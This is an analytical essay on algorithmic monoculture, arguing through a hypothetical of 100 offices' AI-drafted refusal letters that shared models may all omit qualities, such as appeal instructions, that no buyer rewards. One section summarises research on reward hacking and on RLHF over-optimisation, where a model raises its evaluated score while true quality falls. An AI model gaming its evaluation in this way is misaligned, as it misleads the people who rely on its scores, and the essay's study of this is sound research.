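# Algorithmic monoculture and the neglect of attributes that no customer rewards

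## Shared models and the qualities nobody pays for

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from the same parts. Research on it has mostly concerned screening. For example, if several employers use one vendor's software to sort job applicants, an applicant whom the software misjudges is rejected by all of them. Monoculture could also weaken useful qualities of work that no buyer rewards, because commercial software tends to get better at whatever its buyers measure and pay for. If all the buyers use the same software, such a quality could decline in all their work at once, whereas separate systems would lose it in some places and keep it in others. Whether this happens, and whether it is any worse than losing it only in some places, is an open question.

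### What counts as a monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) gives the strict definition of a monoculture, in which "many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm". In the paper's model of hiring, every firm that buys the algorithm's ranking of candidates receives the same list in the same order.

Few real markets are dominated by a single algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the term "monoculture" to systems that are merely "similar in how they were constructed", for instance because they share training data or an underlying model (component sharing). One of its cases is college enrolment software, a market of perhaps five to ten prominent vendors whose methods appear similar. Two colleges could buy different products and still treat the same student badly for the same reason. Kathleen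 Creel, a philosopher, described both versions of monoculture in *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), an interview on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's site. She said that either one algorithm dominates a sector or, in the weaker and more typical form, there are "algorithms made in similar ways using similar data such that they make similar decisions".

In the same interview, her colleague Sarah Bana defined monoculture more loosely, as any circumstance in which algorithms bring about similar outcomes. This definition is less useful because nobody can then ask whether monoculture causes similar outcomes. The last few words of Creel's weaker form have a little of the same problem. It is better to use the word for how developers build the systems and who uses them, and to measure separately how similar the outcomes are. The contrasting case, in which decision-makers use different algorithms, is a polyculture.

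The most important shared part here is the foundation model, which a developer trains on broad data and many organisations then adapt to their own tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are examples. An organisation can adapt a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on the organisation's own examples), or just by giving it written instructions and some added data. A deployment is one organisation's use of a model for one purpose, so a bank that uses the same model to draft letters and look for fraud has two deployments.

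### A hundred refusal letters

Suppose that 100 public offices use AI to draft the letters in which they refuse an application for housing, a permit or a benefit. Each office rewards two things. It wants the letters out quickly and it wants the wording correct, and it chooses, instructs and pays for its software accordingly. No office rewards telling the applicant how to appeal. (Assume that the law does not oblige the letter to explain this; otherwise the check on wording would catch the omission.)

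The offices are the principals here, meaning the parties on whose behalf an AI system acts and whose rewards shape what it does. The applicants read the letters, but they are not principals because they neither choose the software nor pay for it. The line about appeals is an unrewarded attribute, a quality of the work that people value but that no principal measures, pays for or trains for. Most of the hundred managers would probably agree, if asked, that a refusal should explain appeals, but no target, test or contract includes it.

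With 100 unrelated drafting systems, some letters would include the line and others would not. If each system independently had a one-in-five chance of omitting it, two offices chosen at random would both lack it about one time in 25. Correlated neglect means that offices lack the line together more often than independent omissions would produce.

Because all 100 offices reward the same two things, 100 separate systems might all drop the line for the same reason, even without a shared model. Bommasani and colleagues make a parallel point about human hiring managers, who will tend to interview the same people if their companies have identical needs, and will wrongly reject the same people if they have the same prejudices. Finding that every letter lacked the line would therefore not be enough to show that the shared model caused the omission. The fair comparison is with separate systems under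 the same rewards, which may be hard to find once most offices have switched to one supplier.

### Outages, errors, likeness and neglect

Shared models give rise to several worries that are easy to confuse, and evidence for one of them may be poor evidence for another.

If an outage takes the model's provider offline, no office can draft anything, and everybody knows within the hour. A shared error takes longer to surface. If the model cites a repealed regulation, the citation turns up in refusals all over the country, but the offices check wording, so one of their tests will catch the mistake sooner or later. Similar outputs do no harm in themselves. A hundred letters that open with the same stiff sentence may be dull, but if every letter explained appeals, the similarity would be a benefit.

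Correlated neglect need not look like any of these. The software is running, the citations are right, and each office's own figures look excellent, but every letter leaves out the appeal. The letters may still vary widely in tone and length.

Researchers who study algorithmic monoculture mostly measure errors and rejections, for which somebody has the right answer or at least a record of the decision. There is usually no such record for an attribute that no principal measures, so results from hiring or lending apply to it only by analogy.

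### The crop analogy

The word monoculture comes from farming. If every field is planted with the same variety, a single pathogen can destroy the whole harvest, whereas mixed fields would lose only part of it. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that the comparison is common in computer security. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale applied it to credit after the financial crisis, arguing that lenders had converged on similar ways of assessing borrowers and that these methods failed together when the economy worsened.

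The crop analogy is right that uniformity ties many separate risks into one. But a blight is an outside shock, and neglect can happen without one. Even ordinary accuracy can suffer without a shock, since Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms can each rationally adopt a more accurate algorithm and still make worse choices collectively. A blight also destroys what the farmer sells, so he notices it. A closer comparison would be a high-yielding wheat that has slowly lost its flavour in a market that pays by the tonne. This comparison brings back the point about incentives, because breeders who serve such a market might lose the flavour of ten varieties as easily as of one.

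Models also differ from seed in that they can be changed while in use. An office can restore the appeal line by adding a sentence to its instructions, and a provider can change a model for all its customers in an afternoon, whereas a farmer cannot add rust resistance to wheat that is already growing. Lost attributes can therefore be restored sooner, but new losses can also happen faster.

### Do a few models serve most institutions?

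The argument needs many institutions to use AI in work that reaches people, and it needs them to get that AI from few suppliers.

The best count of AI use in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives the share of employer businesses that had used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share was 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in the period to 4 October. The Bureau then changed its question to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Under the new wording, the share was 25.0% in the period to 1 November. Use is clearly rising, but about three in four businesses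 still report none.

Firms' use of AI varies widely by sector and size. In early May, when the national rate was just under 20%, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported rates of 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. Willison calculated from the Census files that, on average over the six surveys to early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50.

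Counting firms understates AI's reach in the workforce, because larger firms are more likely to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the figure was 50% to 60%. Most adopters still used AI narrowly, with 57% using it in three or fewer business functions, so a firm counted as an adopter may use it only for marketing copy and not to draft refusals.

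Other counts are higher, largely because they cover different groups. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms with the roughly 41% of individuals who reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but that figure comes from the spending records of Ramp, a corporate card and expense software company whose customers are not representative of the economy. The gap is wider in Britain, where the government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey of early 2025 in which 16% of all firms, and 21% of those in finance and real estate, had adopted AI, compared with about 75% in a survey by the financial regulators.

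That regulators' survey is still valuable because it covers suppliers. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices the conduct of UK financial firms, published the fourth edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. In the table below, the 2022 and 2024 figures come from the third edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The 2026 figures come from a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

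| UK financial firms that responded | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems or use cases that come from third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Share of the three largest model providers among those that firms named | 18% | 44% | 54% |

The trend in the last row is striking, but the exact numbers deserve some caution. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed in 2026, that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, and that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector. The measure may also have shifted from model providers in general to companies that sell access to a model through an interface. It counts supplier relationships, not how much work each model does, so a bank that runs all its customer letters through one model and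 a single experiment through another has two relationships. Still, third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material in 2026, so the dependence extends beyond trivial uses.

Worldwide figures for finance are similar. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 63% ran internal workflows on external foundation models. The four shares add up to 183%, so the average firm used nearly two of these suppliers, and each supplier sells more than one model. This is therefore monoculture in the wider sense at most. The leading supplier can also change. According to the St. Louis Fed, OpenAI has levelled off on the Ramp index, and Anthropic is now the provider that the most businesses pay.

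These counts also miss some sharing. Ramp's index leaves out free tools and the AI features inside other software. UK firms told the Bank of England in 2024 that they expected embedded or "hidden" models to be among the fastest-growing risks, and 46% said they only partially understood the AI they used. An office that buys a letter-writing package may not know whose model it uses.

The premise holds reasonably well for larger financial firms. It is plausible for big firms in information and professional services, where AI use is high but there are no comparable figures on suppliers. It fails for American business as a whole, because most businesses report no AI use. It is close to an assumption for public offices like the invented hundred. The nearest evidence comes from the 130 central banks and financial regulators in the Cambridge survey. Of these, 65% ran workflows on external foundation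 models, 48% used OpenAI and 24% used no foundation model.

### A chain that can break

Even where many institutions do share a few models, correlated neglect on a harmful scale follows only if several more things are true.

1. The attribute has to weaken in the model to begin with. Training for speed and correct wording might squeeze out the appeal line. It might also leave the line alone, since ordinary training data contain plenty of refusal letters that have one.
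2. The weakness has to survive adaptation. If most offices restore the line with their own instructions or templates, a gap in the shared model never reaches the applicants.
3. Rival suppliers' models need the same gap for the loss to spread across society. Otherwise it stops at one supplier's customers, which could still be a lot of people.
4. The losses have to do more damage together than the same number would do apart. An applicant who never learns of her right to appeal is no worse off because a stranger in another city is in the same position, so the extra harm must come from somewhere else, for instance from the lack of any office with a better letter to copy.
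5. The fault has to last. Applicants, courts or journalists might spot the missing line even though no office measures it, and a single correction by the supplier could then put it back in all 100 offices.

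## How an attribute that no principal rewards is lost

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why people neglect the unrewarded parts of their jobs. They begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill pupils on whatever the tests covered and to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. A reward affects where effort goes as well as how hard people work, but the supporters treated teaching as a single task, for which more reward produces more effort.

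### Effort goes where the reward is

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model, a worker divides effort between tasks and bears a cost that depends on the total effort. The employer sees only imperfect measures of the effort on some tasks, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to those measures. More work on one task makes further work on any other more costly to the worker, so a bigger bonus for one task draws effort away from the rest.

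Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a home contractor resembles the case of the refusal letters. The homeowner can check whether he finishes on time, but she cannot measure his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that he is content to work up to a certain number of hours and does not mind how he divides them. For a fixed fee, he will divide them as she asks. If she adds a bonus for punctuality, however small, he puts all his hours into finishing on time. They prove that when the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract of this kind has no bonus.

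The fall all the way to zero depends on the contractor's indifference, since one who took pride in good advice would go on giving some. Even the weaker claim, that rewards draw effort away from unmeasured work, has a condition. Suppose that test scores measure basic skills perfectly and that nothing measures higher skills. The best bonus for test results is then:

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on basic and higher skills. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one makes effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which effort on higher skills gets harder as the teacher does more of it. If teaching one leaves the teacher less energy for the other, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus for basic skills should shrink, perhaps to nothing. If teaching one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus produces more of both.

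Software does not get tired, so some other resource must be scarce for the theory to apply. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) use a limited computation budget. Their system divides this budget among several qualities of its output, only some of which the evaluation covers. It behaves as if a covered quality had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an uncovered one had only (1 − λ)w. Here w is the quality's true value to the principal, and r is the reward the evaluation gives it. λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation drives behaviour, as opposed to the principal's real aims, which the system may have partly absorbed. Wang and Huang prove that uncovered qualities get less than their ideal share of the budget.

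The size of the shortfall in effort depends on λ. Suppose that speed, correct wording and the appeal line are equally valuable (w = 1 for each), that the office's tests reward only the first two (r = 1 for each), and that λ is 0.8. The weights are then 1, 1 and 0.2. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the appeal line gets about 2% of the effort, whereas an ideal split would give it a third. With λ at 0.5, it gets about 11%. Wang and Huang call the distortion a structural equilibrium that holds whatever the training method. Under their assumptions some distortion is unavoidable, but the theorem is compatible with anything from a trivial shortfall to near-total neglect. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation.

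### Many principals and one agent

The 100 offices differ from the homeowner because they all reward the same system. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) extended the theory to several principals who independently try to influence one agent. Examples of such agents are a broker who sells several manufacturers' goods and a company that answers to both state and federal tax authorities. In the model, each principal announces what it will pay for each possible outcome, and the agent then chooses what to do. Bernheim and Whinston assume that the agent considers only the total payment offered for each outcome, not who pays it. Later work, such as *Intrinsic common agency screening games* (2018), builds on the same assumption.

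In a simplified linear version, offices pay for attributes instead of outcomes. Each office gives each attribute a weight, and the system responds to each attribute's total. Suppose that 60 offices give speed a weight of 3 and wording a weight of 1, while the other 40 do the reverse. The totals are 220 for speed, 180 for wording and zero for the appeal line. Adding a thousand offices that also care only about speed and wording would leave the appeal line at zero, so a large and varied set of customers does not protect an attribute that none of them rewards.

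Adding up the weights also dilutes the preference of an office that does care about appeals. If one of the 60 offices adds a weight of 1 for the line, that weight would be a fifth of the total in a system of its own, but it is only 1 part in 401 in the shared system. A shared model can therefore neglect an attribute that somebody does reward, which separate systems would not do. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, a principal can in effect cancel the others' offers and replace them with its own. A small housing office has no such power over a model provider, although it may be able to restore the line through its own instructions.

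Disagreement among principals might partly protect unmeasured work. *Incentives in Common Agency*, which combines several tasks with several principals, notes that economic theory treats both as obstacles to strong incentives, and the contractor's good advice survived only where incentives were weak. This protection may not carry over to AI, because the provider decides how hard to train the model even when its customers disagree.

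Bernheim and Whinston also prove that, in equilibrium, the principals' combined offers secure the agent's chosen action at the lowest possible total cost. This is efficient only for the principals, because the applicants make no offers and their losses are not counted. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals that take account of everybody it affects. If a manager would want the appeal line but forgot to ask for it, the letter is a failure of direct alignment, and a reminder may be enough to fix it. If she does not care either way, the letter meets her goals and fails only the applicant, so the pressure to change it has to come from outside the office.

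### The omitted-attributes theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study how severe neglect can become. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so past some point more of one means less of another. The person gives an AI system a proxy, an objective that mentions only J of the L attributes (J < L). The system then increases the proxy's value step by step until it reaches or converges to the highest value the resources allow. Each attribute has a minimum value.

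Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in that state. If one were above its floor, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute and get a better score, so the process would not have finished.

In a simple model of the refusal letters, speed, wording and appeals are each scored from zero upwards, and a letter's true value is the sum of the three scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 75. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a constraint of this form in an example about recommending content.) A balanced letter scores 5 on each, for a total of 15. If the proxy includes only speed and wording, the system ends at about 6.1 on each and zero on appeals. This raises the proxy from 10 to 12.2 but lowers the true value from 15 to 12.2, so an office that watched only the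 proxy would conclude that its letters had improved by more than a fifth.

Their second theorem is more alarming, because it shows that under certain conditions the true value eventually falls below any given level. One condition is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for instance, when each additional unit of an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it requires (with some technical assumptions). Another condition is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough to do that much damage. This second condition limits what the theorem implies for the letters, because once a paragraph is missing, the harm doesn't grow unless the letter begins to mislead people about their rights. The first theorem is the relevant one here, and it predicts a complete but bounded loss.

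Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose solutions. One is to make the system hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. For example, an office could require new letters to keep everything the old ones contained. They concede that this is hard to enforce when the attributes to protect are numerous and partly unknown.

The other remedy is to revise the proxy regularly. At each revision, the person picks the attributes that currently matter most relative to their cost. If the system does not waste resources and does not change the world faster than people can react, these revisions produce steady improvement up to a point. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. In the model, however, the person can see the state of every attribute at each revision. An office that does not measure the appeal line cannot see that attribute's state,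 so regular revision helps only if somebody reads the letters for attributes that are not on the list.

The theorems also assume that the system optimises the proxy completely. Real training does not do this, but some evidence suggests that it can still go far enough to do harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training raises the predicted score. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which, once training had moved the model beyond a certain distance from its starting point, the predicted score kept rising while a separate measure of quality fell. The usual training charts did not show the fall. This supports the general mechanism, but the experiment concerns overall quality and does not identify a particular unrewarded attribute.

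### When the attribute costs nothing

In all these models, every attribute competes for effort or resources. Real attributes may not compete, and what happens to the appeal line depends on how it relates to what the offices reward.

Suppose that the letter has to fit on one page and that the offices count every second of drafting. An explanation of appeals then takes space from the legal reasons and adds drafting time. Because it works against both targets, training should reduce it, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem predicts.

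Suppose instead that the letters go out by email, with no limit on length, and that one more sentence adds no delay that anybody records. The office's scores are the same with or without the line, so training on those scores does not determine whether it appears. That may depend on which letters were in the training data, on the random numbers that training started from, or on a stray phrase in the developer's instructions. This is a case of underspecification, in which the objective leaves part of the result open. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a problem for machine learning generally. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems do not cover this case, because in their model more of any attribute always uses up some of the shared resources.

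The line could also survive because it appears alongside something the offices do reward. Suppose the check on wording requires the letter to name the legal ground for the refusal. If most letters in the training data that name the ground also explain how to challenge it, a model that learns to name the ground will probably include the explanation too. This resembles the negative C₁₂ in the teaching example. The protection lasts only while the two stay together, and if an office later rewarded shorter letters, the model might keep the legal ground and drop the line.

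The attribute alone doesn't show which of these cases applies. The same sentence about appeals can be added to an email without displacing anything but takes space from other text on a printed page, so a change in postage or pricing could move it from one case to another.

### Evidence that tuning narrows what a model writes

The theory predicts that training for rewards can remove attributes present in the original data. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this with book reviews. They took 742 books with ten Goodreads reviews each, had several language models write up to ten reviews of each book, and used an automatic classifier to judge whether each review was favourable. They then counted the books whose average score was above 0.95, where 1 means that every review was favourable.

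| Source of the reviews | Books with an average score above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama-2, before tuning | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, which is Llama-2 tuned on example answers | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat, which is Llama-2 tuned with RLHF | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The untuned model was nearly as critical as the human reviewers, so most of the change came from tuning. Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF reduces variety the most. The comparison between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat is weaker evidence for that conclusion, because different teams tuned the two models on different data.

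The loss was also hard to reverse. When Wu and colleagues asked for reviews in the voice of a named person, the figure for Llama-2-chat fell from 82.1% to 58.1%, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed above 97%. Making the models choose words more randomly did not solve the problem either. At the most random setting, only about half of Llama-2-chat's reviews were coherent enough to use.

Narrowing a model's output can also improve it. On 100 easy programming problems, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet used a smaller range of algorithms than human programmers did, but their solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human solution. Tuning had concentrated their output on solutions that people prefer, and people usually prefer code that works.

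The study does not quite measure the loss of an unrewarded attribute. If raters prefer cheerful text, as Wu and colleagues suggest, training penalised criticism, whereas nobody penalises the appeal line. Their results on subject matter are slightly closer to the case of an unrewarded attribute. Llama-2-chat's reviews covered fewer topics per book, and a group of topics around words such as "rob" and "kill" became rarer, which Wu and colleagues describe as a probable side effect of RLHF. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current products. The study is still good evidence that a tuned model will not necessarily produce something just because it appears in the training data. That weakens the hope that the appeal line will survive simply because old refusal letters contain it.

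### Common incentives or a common model?

However, 100 separate systems under the same rewards might drop the line too. Wang and Huang's result supports this objection, because it depends on what the evaluation covers and not on how many organisations use the system.

The objection is right about only some attributes. The table compares separate systems with a shared model while keeping the offices' rewards the same.

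| The appeal line | 100 separate systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Takes room or time from things the offices reward | Most letters lose it | Most letters lose it |
| Costs nothing | Some letters have it and some do not | All letters have it or none do, unless offices adapt the model |
| Comes with something the offices reward | Most letters keep it | Most letters keep it |

When the line competes with rewarded qualities, it is lost mainly because developers face the same incentives. Sharing one model adds little to the loss, though it may add something, because separate developers would train their systems to different degrees and some would stop before the line disappeared. But an office that switched suppliers to get the line back would probably receive the same letter.

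The shared model matters much more when including the line has no downside. Separate systems would each include or omit it by chance, whereas with a shared model one chance outcome applies to everyone. The average loss need not be greater, since the shared model is as likely to include the line as any one of the separate systems. Sharing changes how the losses are distributed, and whether the new distribution is worse is a separate question. The shared model also causes the loss when only one office rewards appeals, because a separate system would have served that office and the shared one does not.

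An experiment could tell the two causes apart. It would keep the offices' targets fixed but have the offices use models from different developers, trained on different data. If the appeal line is still missing everywhere, the targets are probably the cause. If it comes back in some offices, the shared model was at least part of the cause. Keeping the model and adding a target for the appeal line would be less informative, because a new target might restore the line whichever cause had removed it.

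Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama-2-chat, which came from different companies, both wrote far more favourable reviews than people do. This may be because the developers were rewarding the same thing, although overlapping training data could also have contributed.

The remedy also depends on the cause. If common incentives are the cause, buying from ten suppliers instead of one adds expense without restoring the sentence about appeals. The offices, or somebody with authority over them, would have to start rewarding it. If the common model is the cause, a mixture of suppliers would restore the sentence in some offices even if nobody there had thought about appeals.

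### Work that staff did without reward

The comparison so far has been between one AI system and many. But a lot of offices will be replacing people with AI, and those people may have supplied the attribute without being rewarded for it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people may do some work without incentive pay, whereas in most earlier models they do none. They assume, for example, that teachers will teach some higher skills without a bonus, and that a worker may enjoy the job up to a limit. They point out that this effort can have large consequences when a job contains several tasks. It also helps explain why employers so often pay a flat salary even when they could measure part of the work, since a strong bonus for that part would draw effort away from the rest.

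Suppose that before the software arrived, clerks in 70 of the 100 offices ended each refusal with a sentence about appeals. Some had learned this from a predecessor, and others thought a decent official owed it to the applicant. No manager had asked for the sentence, so no manager knew that their office depended on it. When an office buys a drafting system, it bases the requirements on its existing targets, which don't include the appeal sentence. The clerks had room to keep their habit because they earned a salary rather than a bonus tied to targets. Training a system towards a score is more like paying a bonus, so replacing the clerks may also remove that room.

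The applicants in those 70 offices could then lose something real, but monoculture need not be the cause. Separate systems with the same targets might have produced the same result if they had replaced the clerks. Comparing letters from before and after the change would mix the effect of automation with the effect of sharing a model, and critics of a dominant supplier could easily blame the supplier for both.

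The clerks' habits may partly outlast their jobs, because they wrote many of the letters from which a model could learn what a refusal looks like. In Wang and Huang's terms, these letters may be one source of the aims that a system absorbs apart from its rewards. How much survives tuning is uncertain, but the book reviews suggest it may not be much. An office would also have trouble knowing what it has lost, because it never counted the sentence. It could find out by reading a sample of its old letters, preferably before the people who wrote them have left.

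## How far a shared model carries its gaps into each deployment

An office can alter a shared model's letters by training the model further on its own correspondence, giving it instructions and templates, or having a clerk read each draft. Any of these steps could put the appeal line back, or remove it from letters that would otherwise have had it.

Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that when deployed systems share training data or a foundation model, more people will get a bad outcome from every system they deal with. They call this pattern "outcome homogenization." The hypothesis is about people the systems fail, whereas correlated neglect is about qualities missing from the systems' work, so evidence for one needs some reinterpretation before it applies to the other.

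### The homogenization ratio

Suppose that two systems assess the same 100 applicants and each gets 20 of them wrong. If the errors were independent, both systems would fail about 4 people (20% of 20%). If they in fact both fail 12, the homogenization ratio is 12 / 4 = 3. In general, for k systems:

H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Each f is one system's failure rate. A ratio of 1 means that the systems all fail the same person about as often as they would by chance, and 0 means that they never do. Dividing corrects for chance overlap, which is large when systems are inaccurate. The highest possible ratio depends on the failure rates. It is 5 in this example, but 50 for two systems that each fail 2% of people, so the ratio can be very high even when very few people are failed by every system.

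The ratio would miss the worst case if it were applied directly to the refusal letters. If all 100 offices leave the appeal line out of every letter, each office fails every applicant. The share of applicants failed by every office is then 100%, which is also the share expected by chance, so the ratio is 1.

Counting qualities instead of people avoids this problem. Suppose a good refusal letter has 100 qualities that no office rewards, and two offices' letters lack 20 each. The offices would have about 4 gaps in common by chance. If their letters lack the same 20, the ratio of shared gaps to the number expected by chance is 5.

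### Sharing data and sharing a model

Bommasani and colleagues first tested their hypothesis on shared training data. One dataset held 1,000 German credit contracts, and another held US Census survey answers from 3.6 million people. They trained several models to predict different facts about the same person, such as whether she had a job and whether she had health insurance. In the "fixed" condition, all the models learned from one sample of people. In the "disjoint" condition, each model learned from its own sample of the same size, drawn from the same source. They repeated this with four types of model and averaged the results over 25 trials.

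Models trained on the same people generally had the higher ratio, but their error rates were almost identical to those of the other models, so a buyer who compared only accuracy could not have told the two conditions apart. The pattern had exceptions, partly because the people whom every model gets wrong are few and change easily from one training run to the next. The gap between the conditions also closed as the samples grew, because two large samples from one source are nearly the same.

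Averages over racial groups showed little homogenization even where the ratio for individuals was clearly above 1. An audit by group could therefore have missed the homogenization at the individual level.

In the next experiments, the classifiers shared a foundation model instead. For images, Bommasani and colleagues used CLIP, which was trained on a large collection of images and text from the web, to predict whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. For text, they used the language model RoBERTa on four classification tasks, including film reviews and hate speech. They compared several ways of adapting each model, which leave different amounts of the original unchanged. In probing, for example, the foundation model stays as it is, and a simple classifier is trained on its internal representation of each input.

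| Method | What it changes in the foundation model | Homogenization with images | Homogenization with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Uses no foundation model | Highest | Not tested |
| Probing | Nothing | Middle | Highest |
| BitFit, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.08% of its parameters | Not tested | About the same as fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning | All of its parameters | Lowest | About the same as BitFit |

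The models trained from scratch were the most alike, the opposite of what we would expect if sharing a model were what mattered. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that shared data caused this. Those models were trained only on the celebrity photographs, so they all picked up the quirks of that collection, while the models built on CLIP had also been trained on a much wider range of pictures. The researchers did not test this conjecture. If it is right, 100 offices that each built a system from the same small archive of official letters might share more gaps than 100 offices that started from one large model.

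The comparison of probing with fine-tuning fits the hypothesis better, because deployments were most alike under probing, which leaves the shared model untouched. But the amount of sharing is hard to measure. BitFit keeps 99.92% of the original parameters and fine-tuning keeps none, yet the text results were about equally homogeneous. Changing a small fraction of a shared model's parameters can apparently make deployments differ as much as changing all of them.

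### Commercial systems that fail the same people

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They used an audit that had run nine services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ on the same eleven datasets every year from 2020 to 2022. Three services judged whether a text was favourable, three named the emotion in a photographed face, and three recognised spoken commands.

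On all eleven datasets, the three competing services failed together more often than independent errors would predict. In one set of 2,000 spoken commands, their error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 2.7% of the commands, but they were all wrong on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. In many of the datasets, a user whom the best service failed had roughly an even chance of being failed by both of the others.

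Improvements to the services did little for such users. When a service improved, on average only 10% of its corrections were to items that both rivals also got wrong, although these items made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. Amazon's service, for instance, became more accurate on one set of reviews between 2020 and 2021. It corrected its errors on 78 reviews that all three services had got wrong, but made new errors on 78 others that both rivals were already getting wrong. Developers can evidently improve their products for years without reducing the failures common to all of them.

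Toups and colleagues could not tell whether shared components were the cause, because the companies did not disclose how they had built the services. The team also did not know who was using the services, Connor Toups explained in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023). The study therefore shows that commercial systems fail together, but it is weak evidence about why.

A rival explanation is that some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 25 of the 100 applicants in the earlier example have unusual records, and that each system misjudges 70% of these but only one in 30 of the others. Each system still makes 20 errors, but two systems with no parts in common would both fail about 12 people, which gives a ratio of 3. When Toups and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their data, it matched the results only if about a quarter of the items were some 3.5 times harder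 than average, which they considered extreme. They also found that all three services failed on some faces that nearly every human annotator had labelled the same way. Difficulty probably explains part of the overlap, but similar training may be part of why these systems find the same cases difficult.

Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any finding that models agree too much depends on a null model (an assumption about how often independent systems would agree) and on which models and questions the researcher includes. For unrewarded attributes, a quality that competes with what every office rewards is the equivalent of a hard case. The right baseline is therefore separate systems under the same rewards rather than independence, and neither of these studies used it.

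### What the provider and fine-tuning can change

These two studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested classifiers that return a label. Researchers have since studied the hypothesis in real job applications (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*) and in language models, which are closer to the refusal letters. A language model's output passes through several layers of control before it reaches an applicant.

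The bottom layer is the weights, the numbers learned in training, which determine what the model tends to write when nobody tells it otherwise. Only the provider can change them for all customers at once. If the provider restored the appeal line in the weights, every office that had not overridden it would get it back, but the provider has little commercial reason to look for a gap that no customer complains about.

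The provider can also attach standing instructions that the model receives with each customer's request. These are much easier to change than weights and can affect just as many deployments. An instruction to give complete answers might restore the appeal line in every office's letters, while an instruction to be brief might remove it. The offices might not see the instructions, so a manager whose letters suddenly got shorter might not be able to find out why.

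Fine-tuning is the first layer at which one office can differ from another. An office might restore the line about appeals by accident if it trains the model on its own old letters and its clerks used to end them with that line. Fine-tuning won't restore the line if the clerks never wrote it, or if the office trains only on the letters that scored best for speed and wording and those letters happen to leave it out.

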